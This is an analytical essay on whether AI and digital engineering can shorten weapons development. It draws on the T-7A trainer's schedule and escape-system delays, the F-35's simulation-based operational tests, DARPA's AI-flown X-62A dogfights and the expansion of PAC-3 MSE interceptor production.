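### Planned and actual dates

The Air Force began the programme in 2011 to replace the T-38, a trainer that dates from around 1960. Funding and priority decisions delayed the programme. Boeing built two prototypes before there was a contract to bid on. The table uses American fiscal years, which start in October.

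| Event | Planned | Actual or latest forecast | Months after first flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| First prototype flight | | 20 December 2016 | 0 |
| Contract with Boeing | | 27 September 2018 | 21 |
| First flight of a production-representative aircraft | | 28 June 2023 | 78 |
| Start of government-led testing | | December 2023 | 84 |
| Production decision (milestone C) | December 2023 | 23 April 2026 | 112 |
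| Initial operational capability | 2024 | 2027 | up to 132 |
| End of most developmental testing | Fiscal 2025 | April 2028 | 136 |
| Full-rate production decision | September 2025 | Fiscal 2029 | 142 to 153 |

Sources disagree about several of these dates. The War Zone puts the first flight in September 2016, but Air & Space Forces Magazine's *T-X Trainer Makes Its First Flight* describes a 55-minute sortie on 20 December. The more important disagreement is about when testing will end. In its annual review for fiscal 2025, *T-7A Advanced Pilot Training (APT)*, the Pentagon's test office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), expected developmental testing to finish by the end of 2027. In July 2026, GAO gave later dates of April 2028 for most of the testing and May 2029 for lower-priority requirements. DOT&E also gives two dates for the full-rate production decision, a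 formal deadline in early 2028 and a planned date in fiscal 2029.

The Air Force is aiming for initial operational capability in 2027, which *Too easy to fly?* (Seck, 2026) described as still possible in November 2026. Air & Space Forces Magazine gives 2028. The 2027 date would come before most developmental testing ends, because the programme has put off some of the planned capability. Officials told GAO that they had replanned the work to give users a useful capability sooner and the full aircraft later. A T-7A that enters service in 2027 will probably do less than the Air Force expected in 2024.

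In 2023 GAO described the T-7A as nearly ten years behind its initial estimate, while The War Zone counted a delay of three years. GAO was measuring from a much older plan. Most of the ten-year delay seems to have occurred before Boeing had a contract, so digital design can't have caused that part.

### What held the aircraft back

The escape system has caused the most persistent problems. In an ejection, an explosive cord breaks a hole in the canopy, small rockets push the seat out, and software controls when the parachute opens. Before 2016, the Air Force allowed at most a 5% chance of an incapacitating injury. That year it extended the limit to moderate injuries, including concussion. DOT&E reported for fiscal 2023 that the first nine tests exceeded the limits for noise, concussion and injury during parachute opening.

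Small pilots, many of them women, were at particular risk. Collins Aerospace, which makes the seat, says it suits people who weigh between 103 and 245 pounds. If a parachute pulls on people at both ends of that range with the same force, the lighter person slows about 2.4 times as sharply. The Air Force found that the jolt could tear off a pilot's visor and cause concussion. Some industry sources attributed the test results to badly instrumented dummies, and the Air Force did not respond when The War Zone asked about it.

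To test a redesign, engineers put a cockpit and an instrumented dummy on a sled, propel it along rails and fire the seat. After one such test in late 2021, more than 15 months passed before the next, according to Defense One's *Tardy Training Jet Reveals Limits of Digital Design, Air Force Says*. In a high-speed test in June 2024, the seat worked in the right order, but a hose interfered with a switch and could have triggered the wrong ejection mode. The redesigned canopy charge also did not work properly, DOT&E reported. By DOT&E's next review, the Air Force had completed 17 of 22 dynamic tests. The Air Force approved production before full qualification.

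Better computer models could have caught some of this. The effect of a pilot's weight is basic physics, and a detailed model of the moving seat might have shown the hose reaching the switch. Predicting concussion is harder, because it depends on how a head and helmet move in a violent airstream and on data about human injuries. The sled run lasts only moments, so nearly all of the 15 months must have gone to other work, presumably analysis, redesign, getting new parts and arranging the next run. AI could plausibly shorten the analysis and redesign.

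Flight-control software has been another long-running problem. The T-7A's computers turn the pilot's commands into movements of the control surfaces, and they must handle high angles of attack, where the wing meets the air so steeply that the smooth flow over it breaks down. At these angles, the prototypes rocked from side to side. In 2022 the Air Force listed three "aerodynamic instability discoveries" among the causes of delay. Boeing told The War Zone in 2023 that it had resolved the rocking, but it was still testing for high-angle problems in fiscal 2025. It also acknowledged that flight tests could reveal more unexpected problems at high angles.

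A more accurate aerodynamic model would have helped greatly with this, but engineers need measurements from those same conditions to make it accurate. By contrast, they can find ordinary programming faults on a laboratory rig, without a flight. Boeing estimates that it needs four more incremental software releases, and another after that, before the aircraft is usable for its first purpose.

The purchase also includes 46 ground simulators that will let students train in real time with pilots in the air. GAO found that trouble with projectors had led the programme to switch to a slightly less mature type. Testers don't expect to try the simulators linked to an aircraft in flight until July 2027, nearly three years later than planned. This affects the schedule because operational testing cannot begin without a full set of training devices. A digital model of the aircraft would not have revealed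 an unsuitable projector, though a model of the whole training system might have.

Suppliers caused delays too. In 2022 the Air Force cited late designs from subcontractors and shortages of critical parts, and by 2026 a lack of spare parts was keeping test aircraft on the ground. Computer models of the aircraft can do little about these problems, though settling the design earlier lets a company order parts earlier.

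After building the T-7A prototypes, Boeing redesigned the wing and tail and changed the escape, oxygen and electrical systems and the flight software for later aircraft. The prototypes had flown 548.5 hours by late 2024, but DOT&E will use none of those data in its final evaluation. In fiscal 2024, government testers flew the later aircraft for only 46.9 hours. The oxygen system alone needs about 100 hours of flight testing, which is not many for an aircraft that flies every day. Waiting for aircraft, parts, software and permission took far longer than flying.

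### Kendall's judgement and the supporters' defence

In May 2023, shortly after GAO's report on the trainer, then Secretary of the Air Force Frank Kendall said that digital engineering had been "over-hyped" and would not do away with real-world testing, according to The War Zone's *Air Force Boss Gives Reality Check On “Over-Hyped” Digital Engineering Revolution*. He had tried to find reliable data on what it saved, and his best guess was about 20% in cost and time. He also worried that engineers would use the time they saved to keep revising the design.

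Kendall told reporters that the T-7A showed the limits of digital design, because digital tools don't improve engineers' knowledge of how an unfamiliar design will behave. That explains only part of what happened, since a jet trainer is a familiar type of aircraft and the T-7A is far less novel than the hypersonic weapons he gave as another example. Its surprises came where engineers had little experience, such as in meeting the new injury standard and flying at high angles of attack. A few unfamiliar features like these can delay the rest of a conventional aircraft.

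Roper accepted some of the criticism. "Digital engineering isn't magic," he told The War Zone, and it creates a new problem of knowing when to trust the models. He argued that because the T-7A was the first attempt to go fully digital, its engineers were bound to discover which models were accurate and which needed more data. He also blamed fixed-price development contracts and noted that the Air Force had approved the trainer's acquisition plan long before his time. By then he was running Istari, a company that sells digital engineering, so he had a commercial interest in the method's reputation.

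Other supporters of digital design make a more modest claim. Skunk Works, Lockheed Martin's advanced projects division, promotes it mainly as a way to get a prototype flying quickly and start real tests. The T-7A fits that description rather well.

Supporters could also argue that the T-7A never used the whole method. GAO found that the programme has a digital model but no plan for a digital twin, a virtual copy continually updated with data from the real aircraft, or for a digital thread, which would give everyone involved access to those data. GAO thinks both could help officials make better production decisions. The T-7A, the Air Force's pathfinder, is therefore weaker evidence against full digital engineering, though it can't be evidence for it either.

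### How much time the fast design saved

Nobody has published an estimate of how long the T-7A would have taken to design by older methods, so any figure for the time saved depends on an assumption. If the digital design took 36 months, the most that "fewer than three years" allows, and Kendall's 20% saving applies to design, older methods would have taken 45 months and digital tools saved nine. If digital tools instead doubled the speed of design, they saved 36 months.

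The later stages took much longer. The contract competition ended 21 months after the first flight. Another 57 months passed before a production-representative aircraft flew, and six more before the government began its own testing. The production decision came 28 months after that. If the first unit is ready at the end of 2027, another 20 months will have passed, for a total of 132 months after the first flight, or 168 including design. Initial capability would then be about three years late, which would cancel even the more generous estimate of the time saved.

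On these figures, the original design took 21% of the time. Eliminating it would have cut the total from 168 months to 132, a speed-up of only 1.27.

This calculation may understate the benefit of design tools, because much of the work after the first flight was also design. The 57 months between the contract and the production-representative aircraft include the redesign of the wing, tail and escape system. No source divides that period into redesign, manufacture and paperwork. If half of it was redesign, a tool that did all the design work ten times faster would have cut the programme to about 110 months, a speed-up of 1.53 but still far longer than weeks.

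The T-38 shows that physical testing of a jet does not in itself take a decade. Its designers worked with slide rules and drafting tables, yet it entered service in March 1961, 23 months after its first flight. The T-7A will have taken about 54 months from its first production-representative flight, not counting earlier prototype flights. Some of the difference comes from the T-7A being a safer and more capable trainer. The T-38 had no networked simulators and predated the modern rules on concussion.

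### Production during testing

The Air Force is now trying to recover some time by overlapping testing and production. In April 2026 it approved a $219 million contract for the first 14 aircraft (Military Times, *Air Force clears T-7A Red Hawk for low-rate production*, 2026), about two years before most developmental testing is due to end. GAO warned that officials would have limited test information to support the contract, and that heavy overlap between testing and production often leads to higher costs and further delay. GAO's past warnings about this programme have often proved right. In 2023, the Air Force planned to decide on production in February 2025, and programme officials told GAO that the schedule was probably optimistic. The decision came 14 months after the planned date.

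Rodney Stevens, the Air Force official responsible for training aircraft, told Luckenbaugh (2026) in *Air Force Puts Jet Trainer into Production While Developmental Testing Continues* that waiting would have caused more delay. Brigadier General Matthew Leard, who plans for the training command, argued that the T-7A already roughly matches the T-38 and is better in some respects. He said buying early gives maintainers and instructors up to two years of practice before the full aircraft is ready. Their case became more urgent in May 2026, when a T-38 crashed and the Air Force grounded the whole fleet for nine days.

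The Air Force has also limited its risk by planning to approve each of the first three batches separately, and it can buy fewer aircraft or none if tests go badly. The first batch is 4% of the planned 351 aircraft, so even an expensive refit would affect a small part of the fleet. But Boeing started making parts in March 2022, more than four years before the production decision, and the design has changed thousands of times since 2018, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *GAO*. Most of the government tests that remained in late 2025 could still force changes to the software and flight controls.

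Boeing's quick assembly method will do little to speed up delivery of the fleet. Under the 2023 plan, annual orders would rise gradually to 48 aircraft and end in 2034. *Air Force Selects Up To 131 T-7As For Sheppard AFB* (Ryan, 2026) reports that T-7As should begin replacing the T-38s at Sheppard Air Force Base in Texas that same year. If the Air Force orders no more than 48 a year, faster assembly makes each aircraft cheaper to build but does not deliver the last one any sooner.

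### The contract, late requirements and the missing AI

The T-7A is a single programme, and some of its delays have little to do with the speed of design or testing. Boeing won the contract by bidding $9.2 billion for a programme the Air Force had expected to cost $19.2 billion. It agreed to a fixed price for development, and its losses have since passed $1.8 billion. Richard Aboulafia, an aerospace analyst, told The War Zone that no amount of digital engineering can make up for a seriously underpriced contract. A company that loses money on every extra month of work has a reason to finish early, but little reason to pay for more engineers or test equipment.

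Boeing denied that the programme had too few resources. Two people who spoke anonymously to Breaking Defense (2026) blamed the government for failing to hold the company to its terms. If either too few resources or weak enforcement slowed the programme, the T-7A's later stages took longer than they had to, and testing would delay a well-run programme less.

Some requirements also came late. The stricter injury rule dates from 2016, so Boeing knew about it when it bid, but the prototypes were finished that same year. The original requirements did not include an automatic system to stop the aircraft hitting the ground if the pilot loses consciousness, and the Air Force planned to start adding one in fiscal 2026. The contract covers flight only up to 95% of the speed of sound. Students will probably exceed that by accident, so the programme now wants tests up to 105%. These additions make the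 aircraft safer, but each adds work that the 2024 date did not allow for.

The T-7A's digital tools were not AI. People built the models, ran the simulations and wrote the software, so the programme isn't evidence of how well a capable AI would do the same work. GAO gave three main reasons for the latest delays to developmental testing. Two of them, additional engineering analysis and slow software, involve work that AI might speed up considerably. The third was that the test aircraft flew less than planned because of spare parts shortages and problems with maintenance staff, which AI design tools would not have fixed. Those tools might also have made it easier to keep changing the aircraft, and testers had already lost hundreds of hours of flight data to design changes.

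## Simulation in place of flight tests: the F-35 simulator and the AI-flown X-62A

Promoters of digital design expected simulation to replace much of the T-7A's flight testing, but it replaced little. Advanced AI might do better, because it could write the simulator's software, run thousands of virtual missions overnight and search the results for faults. Two American programmes have relied on simulation more heavily than the T-7A did. The F-35 fighter could not finish its operational tests without a simulator, and software that had learned to dogfight in simulation later flew the X-62A, a modified F-16.

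### Combat trials that no range could stage

The F-35 is a stealth fighter that Lockheed Martin builds in three versions, for the US Air Force, Marine Corps and Navy. Its operational testers flew missions over open-air ranges, where emitters on the ground imitated enemy air-defence radars. But the ranges had none of the newest enemy systems and could not place threats as close together as a well-armed country would. The test plan therefore required 64 trials in the Joint Simulation Environment (JSE), a simulator at Naval Air Station Patuxent River in Maryland. DOT&E's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)*, a chapter of its annual report for fiscal 2022, puts these at 42% of all the mission trials the plan required. In 11 trials the F-35s defended against enemy aircraft, in 22 they defended against cruise missiles, and in 31 they fought enemy aircraft, struck ground targets and destroyed air defences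 in one mission.

The F-35 simulator did not replace any flights, because testers used it for trials they could not have flown at all. It made testing more thorough, but the programme also had to wait for the simulator.

### Verification, validation and accreditation

DOT&E would accept the simulator's results only after three steps. Verification checks that the software does what its designers intended. Validation compares the simulator's output with real-world data, here from F-35 flight tests. Accreditation is a formal decision that the simulation is good enough for a stated use.

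To validate the JSE, engineers first compared each component, such as a model of a sensor or a missile, with flight data. By October 2022, the accrediting authority rated 74% of the component packages as likely to pass. Engineers then checked whether the models interacted correctly, because a radar model and a jamming model could each match the data but give wrong results together. Only two known "must-fix" faults remained in October 2022, but DOT&E warned that validation would probably reveal more. Validation did reveal more faults, and the trials began in September 2023.

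A simple calculation shows why the comparison with flight data matters so much. Suppose a missile really hits its target 90% of the time. If testers fire n missiles, the hit rate they observe will typically be off by √(0.09/n), where 0.09 is 0.9 × 0.1. Running a simulator many times removes this random error but not the simulator's bias, b, the gap between its long-run hit rate and the true one. The simulator is therefore about as accurate as n live shots when

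n = 0.09 / b²

| Simulator's bias | Equally accurate number of live shots |
|---|---|
| 2 percentage points | 225 |
| 5 percentage points | 36 |
| 10 percentage points | 9 |
| 30 percentage points | 1 |

A simulator with a bias of two percentage points can replace more live shots than most programmes could afford, while one with a bias of 30 points can replace only one. Testers can't tell the two apart from the simulator's output alone. If they compared only hits and misses, they would need about 36 live shots to measure the bias to within five points, which is as many as the simulator would then replace.

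Validation is useful because one instrumented firing yields thousands of measurements of thrust, drag and what the missile's seeker detects, as well as a hit or a miss. Engineers can then use a seeker model that matches those measurements in any scenario where the seeker operates in similar conditions. The JSE could likewise simulate battles that nobody had flown, because flight data supported its models of the F-35 and its sensors, and only the combination was new. The models of enemy weapons were harder to check because the test ranges did not have those weapons. Engineers presumably relied on intelligence about them, so even an accredited simulator can be wrong about the enemy.

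### Six years late

In 2015 the F-35 programme office transferred work on the simulation from Lockheed Martin to a government team and projected that it would finish in 2017. DOT&E reported in 2019 that the main parts were likely to meet the requirements, although the trials were still nearly four years away. By 2021, according to DOT&E, the schedule had slipped by nearly a year for every year that passed. The team had underestimated the work of fitting many software models together, including F-35 In-A-Box, Lockheed Martin's digital model of the aircraft. Experts from three universities concluded in May 2021 that the effort needed more money and people.

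By then the simulator trials were almost the only testing left. Testers had finished with cyber security, reliability and maintenance by the end of 2020, and an F-35C completed the last open-air trial in June 2021. The programme's executive committee accredited the JSE "with limitations" on 1 September 2023. DOT&E counted 65 remaining deficiencies in the F-35 model, the simulated battlespace and the models of friendly and enemy forces, but judged that the testers could work around them. AFOTEC, the Air Force's operational test centre, dates the last of the 64 missions to 21 September. The simulator trials took at most three weeks, after a 27-month wait.

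DOT&E published its classified report in February 2024, and the Pentagon approved full-rate production in March. If the simulator had been ready when the last open-air trial ended, and the remaining steps had taken the same six months, approval could have come around the start of 2022, more than two years earlier.

The wait for that decision delayed hardly any aircraft. Lockheed Martin had been building F-35s for nearly 13 years, and Breaking Defense counted more than 900 by September 2023. The Marine Corps and the Air Force had declared initial operational capability with earlier software. In May 2021, Lieutenant General Eric Fick, who ran the programme, said, "We are effectively at full-rate production today," according to Defense Daily. The late simulator mainly meant that hundreds of F-35s entered service before operational testers had tried the aircraft against the densest modern defences,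 even on a computer. Since the results are classified, outsiders cannot tell whether the trials revealed faults that are now expensive to fix.

Much of the delay came from writing and integrating software, which capable AI could plausibly do far faster. The JSE is therefore a poor example of a physical bottleneck, and people who expect AI to speed up testing can fairly cite it. They still have to explain where the flight data for validation would come from.

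### New software, new validation

Accreditation covered the F-35 as it was then. DOT&E describes the JSE's validation as a baseline that engineers have to keep updating as the aircraft gains capabilities. The next software version, 30R08, first flew in December 2021, but work to fit a matching aircraft model into the simulator began only in August 2024. The programme planned to have the model accredited in fiscal 2026. *F-35 Lightning II*, a chapter of DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), gives a later date of early fiscal 2027, about five years after the software's first flight. The programme plans to pay for only two more releases of the aircraft model under its initial upgrade contract, although DOT&E wants one for every new set of capabilities.

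Simulation has not shortened the testing of 30R08 much either. The programme office had planned to fly less by testing more in Lockheed Martin's laboratories. DOT&E found in 2021 that the laboratories could not reproduce realistic flight conditions or numbers of targets. Each of the two previous versions took 13 months from first flight to release. By the end of fiscal 2025, 30R08 had taken more than 45 months and at least 13 iterations, instead of the planned three, and still had not reached ordinary units.

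That year testers wrote 17 deficiency reports on the new software, many of them about functions that had worked in earlier versions. Testing for such faults, called regression testing, should be among the easiest kinds to move into a simulator, because engineers can compare the results with flight data from earlier versions. The F-35 programme had the data but lacked good enough laboratories. In an assessment it released later, DOT&E blamed the late upgrades mostly on the ground laboratories, the test aircraft and the way the programme developed software.

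### How machine-learning agents learned to fly the X-62A

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds risky military research, began its Air Combat Evolution programme in 2019 to develop AI that pilots would trust in a dogfight. Its contractors used reinforcement learning, in which a program, or agent, tries actions, receives a numerical reward for good results and adjusts itself over a very large number of attempts. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (2021) describes an agent with several policies, each specialised for part of a fight, and a higher-level policy that chose among them during the fight. The simulator used a detailed model of how an F-16 moves. In practice matches, the agent flew against expert pilots, other teams' agents and simple opponents, some of which behaved like cruise missiles. In August 2020,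 the agent that won the trials beat an experienced F-16 pilot in a simulator.

Another 28 months passed before such agents controlled a real fighter. At least part of that time was spent waiting for the aircraft. The X-62A is a two-seat F-16 that engineers can program to handle like other aircraft. According to the U.S. Air Force, an upgrade completed in 2022 gave it new software and far more computing power. A safety pilot sat on board to take control if the software went wrong.

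The first flights took place between 1 and 16 December 2022. The Air Force Research Laboratory counted 12 flight tests, shared between DARPA's dogfighting agents and the laboratory's own agents for combat beyond visual range. The aircraft was real, but the opponents and weapons were simulated. Engineers could switch agents in minutes, and they could fly an agent, update it with the flight data and fly it again within hours. An official said the aircraft's safety trip system made this possible.

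In DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023), programme manager Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron reported no major issues but "some differences compared to simulation-based results", of which the announcement gives no details. He also said that going straight to the X-62A, without first trying the agents on a smaller aircraft, had saved a year or more.

By September 2023 the programme had made 21 test flights, according to DefenseScoop (2024), and its engineers had changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. That is roughly 5,000 lines per flight, though the line count does not measure how much of the work corrected errors in the simulator. That same month, the X-62A flew in the first in-air dogfight between an AI-controlled fighter and a human-piloted one. Edwards Air Force Base, where the flights took place, says the dogfight came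 less than a year after engineers installed the AI agents.

The X-62A programme moved much faster than F-35 software development, but the tasks were very different. The X-62A programme had to keep one experimental aircraft safe while an AI agent manoeuvred it, while F-35 software has to run sensors, weapons and communications reliably on hundreds of aircraft in combat. Engineers had also been measuring the X-62A's airframe for decades, so the simulator already had a good model of how it flew, and only the AI pilot was new.

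### Results since the first dogfight

*Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), by an Air Force test pilot, reports that the X-62A work did not include real sensors, jamming and other interference, uncooperative opponents, or any mission other than air combat. An agent that beats an opponent whose position it knows may do much worse when it has to find that opponent on a radar.

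Later projects have begun to fill these gaps. DARPA continued the combat demonstrations in 2024, and Kendall, the Air Force secretary who had called digital engineering over-hyped, rode in the X-62A that year while agents responded to a simulated threat. Bolt Flight's *Lockheed Martin Tactical AI Flies Live Missile-Evasion Tests* reports that a Lockheed Martin agent has since flown missile-evasion tests on the X-62A, and that students at the test pilot school helped define the threats and interpret the flight data. Military Aerospace's *Edwards AFB upgrades X-62 VISTA into open autonomy testbed with live sensors* reports that the Air Force is also fitting the aircraft with live sensors so researchers can test how agents combine data from several of them.

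Two further programmes will take the agents beyond the single test aircraft. DARPA's AI Reinforcements project will study fights between several aircraft with incomplete information, and the Air Force's VENOM programme will use operational F-16s as test beds. Such software could eventually fly collaborative combat aircraft, the uncrewed jets that the Air Force wants to accompany its fighters. The earlier flights supplied no data on the new conditions that agents will face at each step, so the researchers are adding flights as well as simulations.

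### Repeated tests and first tests

Simulation can replace a test that repeats, with variations, something engineers have already measured. Once flight data support the model of an F-16, an agent can practise millions of turns within the speeds, heights and manoeuvres those data cover. A new shape, material or sensor has no such data yet, so engineers have to collect some before they can know how far to trust the model. The T-7A's rocking at high angles of attack was a problem of this kind. The JSE fell between these cases. It combined well-measured components in untried ways, and its engineers spent much of their time checking the combinations.

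This distinction limits how much time simulation can save. In the illustrative 144-month programme, suppose half of the 42 months of testing consists of repeated tests, and a perfect simulator does them instantly. Making design ten times faster shortens the programme to 100.8 months, and adding the simulator shortens it to 79.8, an overall speed-up of 1.80. If the simulator could replace 90% of testing, the programme would still take 63 months, mostly because of approval and production.

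American programmes are far from this limit. In its 2026 assessment, GAO compared 48 of them with the practices of leading companies and found that only four had tested or planned to test a complete digital prototype in a simulated operating environment. The four are the Navy's MQ-25 uncrewed tanker, a Navy jammer, an Army assault aircraft and a Space Force missile-warning system. Four programmes plan a full digital twin, and another four plan something similar without real-time data. The MQ-25's existing twin gets new data from the manufacturers only once a quarter, although the Navy plans to automate this.

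GAO found that at least 30 of 41 programmes have tested or will test a complete physical prototype in realistic conditions, but only five plan to connect it to a digital twin or thread that meets GAO's standard. The XM30, an Army fighting vehicle, has one of the better plans. Its officials say they will tie all the data from physical tests and modelling to a digital twin before the vehicle's production trials. Without such a connection, engineers have to update the model by hand after each test or leave it out of date.

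These counts are evidence that few programmes have tried the method, not that it fails. Some of the 48 are old, and the Pentagon requires digital engineering only in programmes that began after 21 December 2023. But officials described obstacles that a new rule would not remove. Those in the Army's Indirect Fire Protection programme, which has not decided whether to build a twin, cited the initial cost of tools and skilled staff, the time to build and validate the model, and possible disputes with contractors over data ownership. In the same survey, 37 programmes reported losing staff. AI could relieve the shortage of modellers, but it would not settle who owns the data.

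### What would reduce the need for new physical data

The surest way to benefit from simulation is to design something close to what engineers have already measured. This worked for the X-62A, but Aschenbrenner expects AI to bring a century of military advances in less than a decade, and weapons a century ahead would bear little resemblance to existing ones. The more radical an AI's design is, the less existing flight data applies to it and the less a simulator helps. Modest improvements could therefore move through testing quickly while the revolutionary weapons in such forecasts still moved slowly.

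Engineers could also learn more from each flight. DOT&E says the F-35 programme needs about 12 properly equipped test aircraft to have eight available for most missions, and it does not expect the programme to have that many. In fiscal 2023, the programme completed only 32 of the 205 flights required for a set of tests on the F-35's upgraded computers. Immature software and aircraft modifications were among the causes, so more instruments, more aircraft and faster programming would all have helped. The X-62A could fly again within hours, which suggests that designing an aircraft for testing can remove much of the waiting.

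Better models would help where engineers understand the physics but need a lot of computing power to simulate it, such as airflow around a wing. An AI trained on flight data from many programmes might predict a new aircraft's behaviour more accurately than one trained only on its predecessor's, if companies and services agreed to share the data. A model that could estimate its own uncertainty would also help engineers choose the few flights that would teach them most. These improvements would not be enough to predict something that nobody has measured on a similar system, such as how a new heat shield wears away in hypersonic flight.

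Schmidt and Guertin (2026), both former directors of the Pentagon's test office, see a large role for AI in testing in *The Pentagon's Revolution in Software-Defined Warfare and Its Testing Dilemma*. They describe early tools that generate test cases from requirements, trace dependencies between systems and reveal gaps that human testers might miss. They also suggest that validated evidence from developmental tests should count towards operational testing, so that operational testers need not repeat the work. But they hold that simulation cannot fully replace live trials with current technology and budgets, and that an inaccurate digital twin would mislead commanders with overly optimistic results. DOT&E also still calls for validation with live data.

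Some of the missing data are about the enemy, and a country cannot get them from its own test flights. An opponent may change tactics or jam a frequency that no model includes. Schmidt and Guertin conclude that testing cannot fully predict what a wily opponent will do, and that designers should make weapons easy to change once new behaviour appears in the field.

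## Missile production: what a better design does not speed up

A weapon that has passed its tests, simulated or real, still has to be manufactured in useful numbers. The PAC-3 MSE, the most advanced interceptor for the American Patriot air-defence system, shows how long that can take after the design is finished. It destroys aircraft, cruise missiles and ballistic missiles in flight. Armies already use it in combat, so building more is almost entirely a matter of production. Even an AI that could design a missile in an afternoon would not by itself increase PAC-3 MSE output.

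### From 600 interceptors a year to 2,000

Lockheed Martin assembles the missile in Camden, Arkansas. In January 2026, Lockheed Martin (2026) announced that it had delivered 620 interceptors in 2025, over 20% more than in 2024. It also announced a seven-year agreement with the Pentagon to raise its annual capacity from about 600 to 2,000. In July, Lockheed Martin (2026) said it would triple capacity by the end of 2030, so the increase is planned to take about five years.

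A $4.7 billion contract in April covered the first year, and a July award of up to $53.86 billion brought the total to $58.62 billion. Lockheed is also spending $8 billion to $9 billion through 2030 on more than 20 munitions plants. It has passed some of the work to its main suppliers. Boeing has a contract worth about $14.7 billion for seekers, the radars in the missiles' noses that find the target, according to Australian Defence Magazine's *Boeing to accelerate PAC-3 MSE seeker output* (2026). L3Harris has a $4.7 billion contract for rocket motors and related parts, according to ExecutiveBiz's *L3Harris Lands $4.7B Lockheed Martin Contract to Produce PAC-3 MSE Propulsion Systems*.

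Much of this is still only promised. The contracts let work start before the two sides have agreed on final terms. *Boeing's $14.7B Lockheed deal aims to triple PAC-3 seekers*, in The Vanguard USA, cites Reuters as reporting that executives have warned that Congress has not yet appropriated money for the framework deals. According to Army Recognition, the Army's 2027 budget requests $12.2 billion for 2,798 interceptors, but $10.9 billion of that is mandatory funding, which is outside the ordinary annual defence budget.

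Output has nevertheless risen faster than Lockheed expected. In November 2025 the head of its missile business projected 750 a year by 2027, according to Shephard's *Lockheed's deal to triple PAC-3 MSE production opens doors to portfolio boost*. By the autumn of 2026 the company was making about 80 a month, or nearly 1,000 a year, its chief operating officer said in Denar's *„Lockheed Martin“ ја зголемува годишната прогноза поради силната побарувачка за ракети*, a Macedonian account of a Bloomberg report. Because a missile takes two years or more to go from order to delivery, most of that rise must come from parts and equipment that Lockheed and its suppliers ordered before the new contracts.

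### What takes two and a half years

*Scaling Patriot Production* (Foreign Policy Research Institute, 2026) gives a lead time of 24 months for the missile and 30 months for its solid rocket motor. Army Recognition gives 34 to 36 months for the missile and says the first interceptors from the 2026 budget should arrive in May 2028, 29 months after the expected contract date. These lead times may be measured from different starting points. Either way, waiting for the missile contract before ordering the motor will delay the missile.

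| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Complete interceptor, order to delivery | 24 months (FPRI) or 34 to 36 (Army Recognition) |
| Solid rocket motor, order to delivery | 30 months (FPRI) |
| New PAC-3 motor buildings, start of construction to opening | 7 to 18 months (June 2026 to some time in 2027) |
| Qualifying a new component supplier | More than a year (FPRI says "multi-year") |
| Tripling annual interceptor capacity | About 5 years |

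To make a solid rocket motor, workers mix an oxidiser, ammonium perchlorate, with powdered aluminium and a rubbery binder. They cast the mixture into a case, let it cure, or harden, and inspect it for cracks, which can make the motor burst when it fires. FPRI blames the long lead times partly on curing. But this kind of propellant usually cures in days or weeks, so curing can explain only a little of the 30 months. Most of the remaining time must be spent waiting for chemicals, cases and a turn on the equipment.

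That matters for the bottleneck argument, because a lead time is different from a limit on output. A factory whose motors each take 30 months can still deliver thousands a year if it has enough of them in progress. Little's law, a rule from operations research, gives the number:

items in progress = output per year × lead time in years

With a lead time of 2.5 years, 1,500 motors are on order or in production at any moment at a rate of 600 a year, and 5,000 at a rate of 2,000 a year. Someone has to order and pay for the additional 3,500 motors before the higher rate is possible. Halving the lead time, for instance by stockpiling the parts that take longest to get, would cut the 5,000 to 2,500. AI might help by predicting shortages and scheduling the work, which chemistry does not limit.

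Motor plants go up comparatively quickly. L3Harris started work on four at Camden in February 2025, with $215.6 million from a joint agreement with the Pentagon. That December, L3Harris (2025) assigned the first order to a new plant there, for the motors of an artillery rocket. For the PAC-3, L3Harris (2026) is paying for two more buildings itself, one for preparing motor cases and the other for casting, curing and final assembly.

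The motor has the longest stated lead time, but the seeker came closest to limiting how many missiles Lockheed could finish in 2025. Boeing makes every PAC-3 MSE seeker at one site in Huntsville, Alabama, and FPRI puts its 2025 deliveries at around 650 to 700, barely more than Lockheed's 620 missiles. Defense Archives' *Pentagon seeks over 300% increase in PAC-3 MSE production from Lockheed Martin* reports that Boeing's October 2025 contracts cover up to 750 seekers a year through 2030. Lockheed is already building missiles faster than that, so either Boeing is producing well above its old plan or Lockheed is using up seekers it had in stock.

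Further down the supply chain, several missiles compete for the same chemicals and casting equipment. L3Harris's motors also go into the THAAD, Tomahawk and Standard missiles, and the Pentagon wants four times as many THAAD interceptors. Production of GMLRS, the artillery rocket, is rising from roughly 6,000 to 14,000 a year, according to AlixPartners' *The missile supply chain crisis in numbers*. Contrary Research's *The American Missile Crisis*, from an investment firm's research arm, argues that the real limit on rocket motors is the supply of ammonium perchlorate, the oxidiser in their propellant. If so, buying more PAC-3 casting equipment could simply move the bottleneck to the chemical plant, or take oxidiser from other missiles.

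The obvious remedy is more suppliers, but each has to go through qualification, the tests and paperwork that show its parts perform like the originals. The Army began looking for another seeker maker in June 2025, and L3Harris (2026) announced an additional supplier for PAC-3 propulsion in May 2026. Some qualification work is slow for physical reasons. For example, a new propellant plant has to show that its motors will still fire safely after years in storage, and engineers can only partly simulate ageing by heating samples. AI could shorten the rest by comparing thousands of measurements from old and new parts and drafting the documents.

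Lockheed also needs more workers, and expects jobs in Camden to rise from 1,200 to about 1,850 while capacity more than triples. If all those employees worked on the PAC-3 MSE, output per worker would roughly double, so Lockheed is already counting on much better equipment or methods.

Some of the delay is economic. In *Solid Rocket Motors for Missile Defense*, Rumbaugh and Karako blame swings in demand and poorly aligned incentives as well as complex supply chains. Their report received funding from Raytheon, Ursa Major and X-Bow, which would benefit from more missile and motor orders, but the argument is plausible because a supplier that has seen orders collapse before will not build a plant for a single year's surge. Lavelle's call for steady orders and adaptable factories addresses the same problem, and the seven-year agreement is an attempt to solve it.

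### The first battery and the sixtieth

The bottleneck argument often does not separate the time to field the first unit from the time to field a militarily useful number. GAO's 12-year average covers only the time to the first unit. For an interceptor, the useful number can be very large. FPRI reports that American and allied forces fired at least 1,700 Patriot interceptors in five weeks of the 2026 war with Iran, including an estimated 225 a day in the first four days. Even at 2,000 a year, the factory would need about 41 days to replace the interceptors fired in one of those four days.

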